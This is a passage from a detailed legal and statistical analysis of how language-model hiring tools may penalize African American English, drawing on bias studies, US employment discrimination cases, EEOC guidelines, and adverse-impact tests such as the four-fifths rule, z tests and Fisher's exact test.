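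The remedy is activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it runs, without further training. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers fed in 7,000 pairs of texts and averaged the difference between the AAE and SAE representations to get a "dialect direction" for each layer. To find the most influential layers, they scrambled the AAE words in a text, restored one layer at a time to its original state, and measured how far each restoration moved the model toward the AAE ending. They then added the dialect direction at the top four layers by this measure whenever the model ran.

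With steering, the models chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening 50% to 66% of the time, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points, but they still often chose SAE. Their choices after SAE openings changed by less than three points. Three AAE speakers compared steered and ordinary continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the ordinary one 10% of the time. Steered models also gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label more often. The researchers did not test whether steering changes a model's rating of an applicant. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model through an online service would need the developer's help to use it.

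### German dialects and Indian interviews

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven varieties, including Bavarian and North Frisian. It paired 350 dialect passages from Wikipedia with standard German versions that a native speaker had checked. In one task, the model read a passage by each of two writers and recommended which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. Llama-3.1-70B consistently sent the dialect writer toward jobs that need less education, and all ten models made some kind of stereotyped choice. In a word-association task, the models linked dialect speakers with "unfriendly" words, although Germans generally regard them as friendly.

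As in the side-by-side study, naming the dialect increased the bias. The task forces the model to give one job to each writer, so it shows the direction of a model's bias better than it predicts how many dialect speakers an ordinary screen would reject. The German findings also complicate the argument from race, because they show that models can be biased against a dialect whose speakers are not a racial minority. An American plaintiff would therefore need evidence specific to AAE, such as Hofmann and colleagues' comparison with Appalachian English.

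Interview transcripts are closer to what a hiring tool reads. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded practice interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. They removed names and places from the transcripts and had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rate them. The Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures, including how likely the speaker was to be hired. A gap remained after they adjusted for features such as vocabulary and sentence length. They then added names to the Indian transcripts, but varying the gender, caste or region the names suggested did not significantly change the scores.

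This shows that a test using names can find no difference even when a gap between groups of speakers persists. Indian English may not have caused the gap, though, because the two groups gave different answers. The Indian participants were university students aged 18 to 23, while half of the others were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe.

### Why tests with names can point the other way

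In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district, each containing a résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing names, titles and pronouns. Eight models rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend hiring each candidate.

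The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version, describes the advantage as slight and suggests it comes from later stages of training in which developers try to correct bias. Its *Supplemental Material*, which covers 11 models, reports differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates.

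A larger, newer test supports the same conclusion. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name and asked whether to call each one for a phone screen. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference.

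These results count against a claim that current models penalize Black-sounding names. A defendant could also cite them as evidence that the models do not disadvantage Black applicants, but neither experiment varied the applicant's language. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, all eight versions of a file contained the same interview answers, so any deduction for AAE applied equally to all eight and could not be detected by comparing them. Gao and colleagues' profiles were lists of schools, jobs and dates, with no prose in which a dialect could appear.

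Suppose a model adds 0.1 points for a Black-sounding name and subtracts 0.3 for AAE. A test that varied only the names would show a 0.1-point advantage for Black applicants, but an applicant with a Black-sounding name who wrote in AAE would lose 0.2 points overall. Something like this may happen in practice. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black-sounding names more than any other model in Gao and colleagues' test, but in the side-by-side study it rated AAE tweets as less articulate than SAE tweets with the same meaning.

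Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and call such experiments "a conservative measure of disparate impact." After they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, software could still predict applicants' race quite accurately, and they mention dialect as one clue that might remain. Removing the clues also made little difference to the selection rates of the real applicants.

GPT-3.5 rated the applicants' own interview answers, and about 45% of the applicants were Black. Black applicants received the top score more often than white applicants but scored 4 or higher less often, and the estimates were imprecise. A very large penalty on AAE would probably have put Black applicants at a clearer disadvantage, unless few applicants used AAE in a formal interview, the transcription software standardized their grammar, or the Black applicants were better qualified.

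### Use in a legal dispute

A matched-guise experiment isolates dialect as a cause. If the same answer scores higher in SAE, an employer cannot attribute the applicant's low score to a weak answer. Hofmann and colleagues' work can also help a plaintiff connect dialect to race, because the stereotypes that the models attached to AAE resemble those that white Americans once held about Black people. If a vendor's name-based audit finds no bias, the plaintiff can reply that it did not test dialect.

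The choice of models and texts limits what these dialect experiments can show. GPT-5 Mini is the most recent model tested, and its results don't establish how the stronger models of late 2026 behave. Most of the AAE evidence comes from tweets. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses recorded interviews instead, but it tests whether models recognize and continue AAE, not how they rate its speakers.

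Paired texts also cannot provide the selection rates that a disparate-impact claim needs, and a large gap between dialects may produce a much smaller gap between races. Suppose a tool passes 50% of applicants who write in SAE and 40% of those who write in AAE. If 30% of Black applicants write in AAE, 47% of Black applicants pass, and the ten-point gap between dialects becomes a three-point gap between Black applicants and a group that writes only in SAE. None of these experiments measured how many applicants write their applications in AAE. Gaebler and colleagues came closest to providing selection rates because they calculated them for real applicants, but as far as they knew, the school district did not use a model to choose its teachers.

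## Accent and dialect cases in American courts

No leading employment case is mainly about AAE, so a plaintiff has to argue from decisions about foreign accents, bilingual workers and hairstyles. The best-known American ruling on AAE, the 1979 Ann Arbor case, concerned a school district's duties to its pupils. Trial courts leave many decisions unpublished, so there may be a little-known ruling on a job applicant's AAE. Employees lost most of the cases that lawyers cite on speech at work, but the courts' reasons often don't apply well to an automated hiring tool.

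### Fragante and the material-interference test

Manuel Fragante, an American citizen from Manila, moved to Hawaii in 1981 and applied to be a clerk in Honolulu's motor vehicle licensing office. He earned the highest score on the written test. According to Quimbee's summary of *Fragante v. City & County of Honolulu*, a clerk there had to give information aloud to 200 to 300 people a day. Two interviewers found Fragante's accent hard to understand, and the city hired other people. The trial court's opinion, *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1987), reproduces the interviewers' notes. One reads, "Heavy Filipino accent. Would be difficult to understand over telephone." In another, the interviewer described the accent as a major drawback but considered Fragante "otherwise, a good candidate."

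Fragante sued in federal district court in Hawaii, alleging disparate treatment because of his national origin, accent and race. An industrial psychologist testified that the interview and its rating system were entirely subjective, though he did not know the office's work and had never spoken to Fragante. The city won, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the judgment in 1989.

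Judge Trott, writing for the appeals court, described the city's objection as a "perceived deficiency in relevant oral communication skills." The court held that an employer may reject someone for an accent only if the accent materially interferes with doing the job. Because accent and national origin are often inseparable, and an employer could use "communication skills" as a cover for prejudice, the court told trial judges to examine such explanations closely. It accepted the interviewers' explanation in Fragante's case as honest.

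Workers can win under the same approach. In *Carino v. University of Oklahoma Board of Regents* (1984), the university had demoted a Filipino American from his position as supervisor of a dental laboratory. The Tenth Circuit ruled for him because his accent did not stop him from doing the work.

The test should be harder for an employer to meet when the applicant's answers are written. People at a licensing counter need to understand the clerk at once, whereas a recruiter can reread a written answer. Some AAE forms mislead readers who don't know them, as Rickford's experiment with "She bin married" showed, but an employer relying on that would need to show that such misunderstandings affect the work. A hiring tool's low score does not establish this, because the tool may have marked down an answer that everyone in the office would understand.

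### Kahakua and a local variety of English

The Ninth Circuit's *Kahakua v. Friday* (1989) is closer to the situation of AAE speakers, because the workers had grown up in the United States speaking a local variety of English. James Kahakua, of Hawaiian, Japanese and European descent, and George Kitazaki, of Japanese descent, worked for the National Weather Service in Honolulu. Both reportedly spoke Hawaiian Creole English, which people in Hawaii call Pidgin. In 1985 and 1986 they applied for a job that included giving weather information by telephone and in voice recordings.

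Each candidate recorded a sample broadcast. In 1985 the manager, Clarence Lee, chose a white candidate because he thought that candidate had the best broadcast voice. In 1986 an outside expert ranked another white candidate's tape first, Kitazaki's second and Kahakua's third, and Lee also preferred the first. Kahakua and Kitazaki argued that they had lost because of their accents, which they called "integrally related to their race and national origin."

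The trial judge disagreed, finding after conflicting testimony that the men's speech came from their "economic status, environment, and education." By that reasoning, almost no way of speaking, including a Filipino accent, would count as a racial or national trait, since everyone learns to speak from the people around them. But the variety a child learns depends on who lives nearby, which in the United States has a great deal to do with race.

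The Ninth Circuit did not adopt the trial judge's reasoning. It declined to decide whether the accent was a function of race or national origin, and held that the men would lose either way because Lee had rejected them for "comparatively lower verbal skills." Verbal skill is hard to separate from accent when the evidence is how someone sounds on a tape. An employer using AI could make a similar distinction by relying on a "communication score" and denying that dialect affected it. An AAE plaintiff could respond with a matched-guise test showing that the score partly measures dialect.

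The disparate-impact claim failed because the court found that six applicants were too few to show anything. Of the six who applied in 1985, the two who were not white still had insecure jobs in November 1986, while three of the four white applicants had found secure posts and the fourth had retired. The arithmetic supports the court's conclusion. If chance alone had determined which two applicants remained at risk, the probability of this pair would have been one in 15, or about 7%. Even the most lopsided result possible would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

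The figures also concerned ancestry, not dialect. Before the 1986 vacancy, four of the office's five weather service specialists were Japanese American, and the opinion leaves open whether any of them spoke Hawaiian Creole. An employer that hires many Black applicants who write in SAE could cite similar figures to defend a tool that penalizes AAE.

*Kahakua* is an unpublished decision, so later courts need not follow it. It is useful to an employer mainly as an example of an explanation that judges have accepted.

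### Matsuda's critique

In *Voices of America* (1991), the law professor Mari Matsuda argued that the courts in both cases had accepted employers' judgments of intelligibility without asking whether prejudice affected what they heard. Everyone has an accent, she wrote, but people notice only the accents that differ from those of the powerful. A linguist had testified that Fragante spoke grammatical English and that prejudice against Filipino accents could make some listeners stop trying to understand him. Matsuda read the trial transcript and judged his grammar closer to standard English than that of anyone else in the courtroom, including the lawyers and the judge.

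She proposed that courts ask four questions:

1. What level of communication does the job need?
2. Did the employer evaluate the candidate's speech fairly?
3. Could the people the candidate would deal with understand the candidate, leaving aside those whose prejudice gets in the way?
4. Could the employer reasonably accommodate any difficulty that remains?

Employers have a reasonable answer to the third question. A licensing office serves whoever walks in, including people who have never heard a Filipino accent, and it cannot train them to understand one. If an interviewer struggles to follow a candidate, that is some evidence of how well customers will understand the candidate. Matsuda's test would also require expert evidence about speech in ordinary hiring disputes. Such evidence is expensive, and experts disagree, as they did in *Kahakua*.

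This answer works better when customers are unfamiliar with an accent than when they are prejudiced against it. Title VII generally does not let an employer reject someone because customers dislike the person's race or origin, and a customer who refuses to listen is expressing that dislike. But it is hard to tell the two kinds of customer apart. For a text-scoring tool, Matsuda's second question matters most, because an employer that has never checked how its tool treats AAE cannot show that it evaluated the writing fairly.

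### English-only rules and the speaker's choice

Courts have been less sympathetic when they thought a worker could speak differently. Hector Garcia was a bilingual Mexican American salesman at a lumber store in Brownsville, Texas. The store let its staff speak Spanish to Spanish-speaking customers but not to each other while working. When a coworker asked about an item for a customer, Garcia answered in Spanish that it was out of stock, and the store fired him. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), the Fifth Circuit ruled for the store. It reasoned that a bilingual person chooses which language to use, and that a rule has no disparate impact if affected workers can easily follow it and break it only by preference.

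The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Garcia v. Spun Steak Co.* (1993). A California meat company where 24 of the 33 workers spoke Spanish required English on the job after complaints that two employees had insulted coworkers. Workers could still speak Spanish at lunch and during breaks. The court held that the rule did not significantly harm employees who were fluent in both languages, even if they preferred Spanish and valued it as part of their culture.

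An employer could say the same of AAE. Many of its speakers switch to SAE at work (code-switching), and applicants have time to edit what they write. *Gloor* and *Spun Steak* would be serious obstacles for an applicant who code-switches fluently but chose to use AAE in a cover letter.

Both decisions leave open whether the law protects people who cannot switch languages easily. The *Gloor* court said that language might be as fixed as skin color for someone who speaks only one language or has difficulty using another. The *Spun Steak* court sent part of the case back to determine whether the rule harmed any worker with very limited English. The ability to switch is harder to judge with dialects, because someone who writes mostly in SAE may not notice a missing verb ending the way a Spanish speaker notices that she is speaking Spanish. Hofmann and colleagues found that a single AAE feature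 can trigger a model's stereotypes, so partial switching may not protect an applicant.

Workers also can't comply with a rule they don't know about. The employees in both cases had been told which language to use and when. Employers don't warn applicants in job advertisements that a reward model will deduct points for AAE, and they may not know it themselves. The argument from choice is therefore much weaker for a hidden penalty, although an employer could reply that applicants already know that formal writing calls for SAE.

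### The EEOC's national origin guidelines

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, took a broader view than the courts. Its 1980 *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of National Origin* define such discrimination to include denying someone an equal opportunity because they have the "physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national origin group." The agency presumes that a rule requiring English at all times is unlawful, but accepts one limited to certain times if the employer can show business necessity. It treats punishing an employee for breaking a rule the employer never announced as evidence of discrimination. That provision concerns English-only rules, but the same reasoning would help an applicant who lost points under an undisclosed standard.

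The guidelines also list selection practices that may discriminate, including rejecting people for a foreign accent or for an inability to communicate well in English. AAE doesn't fit either example well because it is neither foreign nor a failure to communicate in English. A plaintiff could argue that African Americans are a national origin group with its own linguistic characteristics. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016) supports this argument a little by treating ethnicity as a form of national origin and recognizing claims that combine national origin with another protected trait. Race is still the more natural basis for an AAE claim.

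Congress did not give the EEOC power to make binding rules about what Title VII forbids, so courts follow its guidelines only when they find them persuasive. The *Spun Steak* court refused to apply the guidelines' presumption against English-only rules because a plaintiff has to prove a disparate impact before the employer must justify the rule.

The EEOC now gives much the same reason for withdrawing the guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency says the presumption conflicts with the burden of proof that the 1991 amendments to Title VII place on the plaintiff. The agency scheduled the rescission as a final rule for July 2026 and had not opened it to public comment.

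The agency seems to have missed that date. On August 26, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *EEOC's 2026 National Enforcement Plan and Related Actions* (2026) still described the rescission as expected. On October 8, the law firm Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC's Renewed Focus* presented the guidelines' position on English-only rules as the EEOC's current view and mentioned no rescission. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rescission by early December 2026, so the guidelines are probably still in force, but a lawyer should check the Federal Register for a rescission notice before citing them.

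The EEOC is unlikely to take up an AAE speaker's case. In November 2025 it removed a passage about English-only rules from its web page on national origin, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) counts two national origin suits by the agency in fiscal year 2025, down from five the year before. Both of the 2025 suits alleged bias against American workers, and none of the earlier five did. Ogletree Deakins reports that the national enforcement plan of June 2026 moves the agency away from disparate-impact cases, though 14 states have said they will keep bringing them. AAE speakers are American workers, but the agency's new priority concerns employers that prefer foreign workers or penalize people for speaking English at all.

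Rescission would remove a definition that helps plaintiffs, but it would not change Title VII itself, and private plaintiffs could still sue under the statute.

### Race and unchangeable traits

In 2010, Catastrophe Management Solutions, an insurance claims company in Mobile, Alabama, offered Chastity Jones, a Black woman, a job in customer service. A human resources manager then told her she could not keep her dreadlocks because they "tend to get messy." Jones refused to cut them, and the company withdrew the offer. The EEOC sued for disparate treatment, arguing that dreadlocks are culturally and physically associated with Black people.

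The Eleventh Circuit rejected the claim in *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016). It held that Title VII protects people from discrimination based on immutable traits, meaning traits they cannot change. An employer may not reject someone for the natural texture of Black hair but may reject them for a hairstyle, even one closely associated with Black people. The court relied partly on *Gloor*, a case about language.

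Three judges dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case in 2017, citing *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), in which the Supreme Court treated penalizing a woman for being too aggressive as sex discrimination. Aggressiveness is not an unchangeable trait of women, but the employer objected to it because of a stereotype about how women should behave. By the same reasoning, marking someone down as ignorant for writing in AAE would be race discrimination if it stemmed from a stereotype about Black people.

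A dialect is harder to change than a hairstyle. Children acquire their first dialect without choosing it, and adults may need years to learn another without traces of the first. Still, a court that follows *Catastrophe Management* would probably treat AAE as changeable, especially in writing. An employer in Alabama, Florida or Georgia, the states the Eleventh Circuit covers, could therefore have a strong defense to a disparate-treatment claim based only on a rule requiring SAE.

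The defense that applicants could have changed their dialect should fail if the employer used dialect to avoid hiring Black people, because race would then be the reason for the decision. Similarly, an employer could not lawfully reject people for living in a Black neighborhood in order to keep out Black workers, even though people can move.

The doctrine that only unchangeable traits are protected does not defeat a disparate-impact claim either. The workers in *Griggs* won even though lacking a high school diploma is a changeable trait. Changeability still matters under *Gloor* and *Spun Steak*, because a rule that everyone can easily follow may exclude nobody. But how many people a rule actually excludes is a factual question that can be answered with evidence about applicants.

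State law may also avoid the problem. California's employment statute defines race to include traits associated with it and gives hair texture and protective hairstyles as examples, without limiting the definition to them. A plaintiff there could argue that AAE is another such trait, although the legislature was addressing hair discrimination.

### Dialect as a proxy and dialect as a neutral rule

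These cases leave an AAE speaker with two arguments that are often confused. In a disparate-treatment claim, the plaintiff argues that the employer used dialect as a proxy for race, marking down AAE because Black people speak it. She has to prove that motive, which she might do by showing that the employer overlooks nonstandard grammar from white applicants but rejects Black applicants for it.

Proof that an employer knew a practice hurts Black applicants is usually not enough to establish intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court required that the decision-maker act at least partly because of the harm to the group, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts also use its definition of intent in employment suits. A company that reads an audit showing that its tool penalizes AAE and keeps using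 the tool to save money has acted in spite of the harm. The audit would still be useful evidence, particularly if the company then lied about why it kept the tool.

A plaintiff might also argue that the model itself treated her worse because of race, since Hofmann and colleagues found that models attach old racial stereotypes to AAE. But Title VII regulates employers and certain other organizations, so a court would have to treat a statistical association inside the model as the employer's motive. That would be a large step if nobody at the company knew of the association.

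In a disparate-impact claim, a preference for Standard American English is the neutral rule and race is the protected trait. The plaintiff therefore does not have to show that Title VII protects dialect, just as the *Griggs* plaintiffs did not have to show that it protects people without diplomas. The trial judge in *Kahakua* found that speech comes from environment and education, but that finding would not defeat the claim, since the diploma rule in *Griggs* excluded so many Black workers because of unequal schooling.

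A disparate-impact claim under Title VII is the better argument against a reward model that nobody designed to penalize African American English (AAE), because it does not depend on what the annotators or the developer intended. However, the Justice Department attacked Title VII's disparate-impact provisions in June 2026.

Automation also makes one part of the proof easier than it was for Kahakua and Kitazaki, whose case involved six applicants and a manager's opinion of their voices. A hiring tool may score thousands of people by the same procedure, which gives a plaintiff a specific practice to challenge and enough results to compare, if she can obtain the scores and data on the applicants' race.

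## The statistical tests regulators use, applied to a dialect penalty

A plaintiff bringing a disparate-impact claim under Title VII must show that a practice causes a disparity between groups, but the statute sets no minimum size for that disparity. Federal agencies compare the groups' selection rates as a ratio, and courts use tests of statistical significance. New York City later adapted the ratio to tools that produce scores. All of these tests compare groups defined by race, ethnicity or sex. A dialect penalty harms only the members of a group who write in the dialect, so the tests understate its effect on them.

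### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC, the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover any procedure an employer uses to choose people. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) applied them to software, including AI, that makes or informs hiring decisions. The agency took that document off its website in January 2025.

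The guidelines start from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass, and compare each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which the agencies issued to explain the guidelines, gives an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the white rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

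The agencies did not mean the rule to settle every case. In one of their examples, an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would not act on so few hires. They would also act on some ratios well above 0.8. In another example, a ban on applicants with arrest records rejects 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. If the numbers were large enough to rule out chance, the agencies would call that adverse impact. This example is relevant to dialect claims because a penalty that affects a minority of Black applicants also looks small when measured by selection rates.

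Statisticians criticized the rule early on. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that it can often flag fair procedures and clear unfair ones. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of passing, regardless of race, and 50 Black and 100 white people apply. The Black pass rate divided by the white pass rate will fall below 0.8 by chance in about one hiring round in ten.

### Two standard deviations

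The Supreme Court used probability to assess disparities in two 1977 cases about intentional discrimination, and courts later applied the same arithmetic to disparate impact. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican American. Of the 870 people the county had summoned over 11 years, 339 were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court observed that in large samples, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation.

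In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the size of the hiring shortfall depended heavily on which labor market was used for comparison. A district in the suburbs of St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. If the relevant labor market included the city, 15.4% of qualified teachers were Black and the shortfall exceeded six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7% and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which market was correct.

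To compare the pass rates of two groups of applicants, statisticians use a version known as the z test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate for both groups together. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference if the tool treats the groups alike. In that case, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. A z at that threshold does not mean there is a 5% chance that the tool is fair.

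Because the formula includes n₁ and n₂, a gap that is insignificant at a small firm can be significant at a large one. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and cadets and more than 99% of white ones passed a hair drug test, a ratio of about 0.99. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, still found enough evidence of disparate impact because the difference, over eight years and thousands of tests, was far too large to be due to chance. It declined to require that the gap also be large in practical terms.

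The Sixth Circuit had already held in *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005) that meeting the four-fifths rule does not prove the absence of adverse impact. In *Howe v. City of Akron* (2015), it called the rule its starting point and said it had also used other statistical tests. The EEOC cited all three decisions in 2023 when it called the rule "merely a rule of thumb." It also suggested that employers ask a vendor which standard the vendor had used to check its tool.

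### Fisher's exact test for small groups

The z test relies on an approximation that breaks down when few people apply or few pass. Fisher's exact test counts the possibilities directly, and DCI Consulting (2010) lists it with the two-standard-deviation test as one of the two significance tests that analysts most often use for adverse impact. If m people pass out of two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, and the tool ignores group membership, the probability that exactly k of them come from the first group is

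P(k) = C(n₁, k) × C(n₂, m − k) / C(n₁ + n₂, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the actual result and of every result at least as unfavorable to the group. A two-sided test also counts equally improbable results in the other direction.

In the agencies' example of three men and one woman hired, a fair employer would have about an 18% chance of hiring no women and about a 42% chance of hiring exactly one. The chance of hiring one or none is therefore about 59%, which explains why the agencies would not act on that ratio of 0.67. The one-in-15 probability for the Honolulu weather forecasters in *Kahakua* comes from the same calculation.

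### New York City's ratio for scores

A tool that gives each applicant a number has no selection rate until someone picks a cutoff. New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, in force since July 2023, deals with this by using the middle score in the sample:

scoring rate = share of a group scoring above the sample median

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. The rule does not require a ratio by dialect, and it sets no minimum ratio.

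### A screener that penalizes AAE

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen written answers. The model passes 50% of answers in Standard American English (SAE) and 30% of answers in African American English (AAE), regardless of the writer's race. The 1,000 white applicants all write in SAE. Of the 500 Black applicants, 150 write in AAE and 350 in SAE. These figures are invented.

The tool passes 500 white applicants, or 50%. It passes 175 of the Black applicants who write in SAE and 45 of those who write in AAE, which makes 220, or 44%. The impact ratio is 0.44/0.50 = 0.88, so the employer meets the four-fifths rule. But the overall pass rate is 48%, and

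z = 0.06 / √[0.48 × 0.52 × (1/500 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 2.19

A tool that ignored race would produce a gap this large in about 3% of hiring rounds, so the difference is statistically significant.

| Groups compared | Applicants | Pass rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 500 and 1,000 | 44% and 50% | 0.88 | 2.19 |
| Black and white | 50 and 100 | 44% and 50% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
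| AAE and SAE | 150 and 1,350 | 30% and 50% | 0.60 | 4.65 |

If an employer with a tenth as many applicants used the same tool and had the same pass rates, z would fall to 0.69, and Fisher's two-sided test would give a probability of about 0.6. A plaintiff who sued that employer would have no statistical evidence of a racial gap, even though the model treated her exactly as the larger employer's did. The example uses the average outcome, but real results vary around it, so even the larger employer's gap would reach significance in only about six rounds out of ten.

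Comparing by dialect gives a ratio of 0.60, far below four-fifths. The racial comparison hides most of this because 70% of the Black applicants write in SAE and lose nothing. If all white applicants write in SAE, and the tool treats each dialect the same whoever uses it, then

impact ratio by race = 1 − q(1 − d)

where q is the share of Black applicants who write in AAE and d is the pass rate for AAE answers divided by the rate for SAE answers. In the example this is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. With the same penalty, the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if more than half of the Black applicants wrote in AAE. An employer could reject every single answer in AAE and still satisfy the four-fifths rule, provided that no more than a fifth of Black applicants used it. Any white applicants whose writing the tool also marked down would dilute the penalty further.

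The results also depend on the cutoff. Suppose the scores in each dialect follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the employer raises the cutoff until only 5% of SAE answers pass. About 1.5% of AAE answers then pass, because the same difference in averages reduces the pass rate by a larger proportion when the cutoff is high. The ratio by race falls to about 0.79, just under four-fifths, but z drops to about 0.9 because so few people pass. The four-fifths rule now indicates adverse impact and the z test does not, the reverse of the result at the lower cutoff. New York City's ratio is 0.88 in both cases, because it depends on the median and not on the employer's cutoff. An applicant rejected in a highly selective process therefore has reason to ask for results at the actual cutoff.

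### Pooling results across employers

A vendor may sell one screening tool to hundreds of firms, each with too few applicants for a reliable test. When an employer's own figures indicate adverse impact but cover too few people to be reliable, the guidelines let agencies consider results over a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Combined data from ten employers with 50 Black and 100 white applicants each would give a z of 2.19. But at a selection-rate ratio of 0.88, each employer could argue that its own figures do not indicate adverse impact and that this provision therefore does not apply. A court that considers the guidelines persuasive but not binding could still admit the combined data.

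Adding up the totals across firms can mislead. If Black applicants are more likely to apply to firms that reject nearly everyone, the combined figures will show a racial gap even if every firm treats the races alike. A statistician would compare applicants within each firm and then combine the differences. The firms would also need to have used the same model, instructions and kind of question.

### Whether a claimant can count AAE writers separately

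A plaintiff would prefer to compare Black applicants who write in AAE with white applicants, because the ratio would be 0.60. The guidelines give her little support, since they list the racial and ethnic groups for which employers must keep figures and don't include dialect groups. In their answers on the guidelines, the agencies say that employers need not compare subgroups such as Black women, reasoning that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on a whole race or sex is unlikely to harm part of it. The invented screener does harm Black applicants who write in AAE, yet it has no adverse impact on Black applicants as a whole, at least by the four-fifths rule. The agencies add in the same answer that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

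By 2023 the EEOC had gone further and recognized adverse impact on people with a combination of protected traits, such as Asian women. But "Black and writes in AAE" combines a protected trait with an unprotected one. The Supreme Court accepted a combination of that kind in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), in which a company hired fathers of preschool children but not mothers. That was a case of different treatment, however, because the company had one rule for women and another for men, while the screener applies the same rule to everyone.

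The closest disparate-impact precedents concern age. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit let workers aged 50 and over compare themselves with younger colleagues, although the federal age discrimination statute protects everyone from 40 up. The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had refused to allow such comparisons. *Karlo* relied on *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which Black state employees passed a promotion exam at 68% of the white rate. The state promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates and argued that this made up for the disparity in exam results. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting some Black employees does not compensate others whom the exam unfairly excluded.

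*Teal* helps an AAE speaker in two ways. She can challenge the screening tool even if the employer's recruiters later hire enough Black applicants to balance the total. Under the guidelines, federal agencies will usually not challenge a single step when the whole process shows no adverse impact, but this enforcement policy does not bind her. She can also argue that an employer's fair treatment of Black applicants who write in SAE does not defeat her claim.

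An employer has a good reply to the second argument, because the plaintiffs in *Teal* compared all the Black candidates who took the exam with all the white ones. If a plaintiff may define her group by the feature the tool marks down, she can find a disparate impact in almost any requirement. A spelling test, for example, severely affects applicants who spell badly, whether they are Black or white. Comparing Black AAE writers with white SAE writers shows how dialect affects scores, but it cannot establish that the burden falls more heavily on one race. Courts will therefore probably insist on comparing all qualified Black applicants with all qualified white ones.

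Once the racial gap is significant, figures by dialect help explain its cause. In the example, Black applicants who write in SAE pass at the same rate as white applicants, so the whole racial gap comes from the 150 who write in AAE. A plaintiff would need reliable dialect labels to show this. Software often mislabels text as AAE, so people who know the dialect would have to label the answers without seeing the scores.

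### What a paired test adds

In the audits, researchers compared scores for the same content in two dialects. For pass-or-fail decisions they can use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the two versions get different results:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of pairs in which only the SAE version passes and c the number in which only the AAE version passes.

Suppose the plaintiff's experts rewrite the 150 AAE answers in SAE without changing their content and run both versions through the employer's tool. In 36 cases only the SAE version passes, and in six only the original does. The result is z = 30/√42, or about 4.6. Pairing makes the test sensitive because each answer is compared with its own rewrite, so differences in the applicants' ability cancel out. The test uses no information about race, so it would give the same result if every writer were white.

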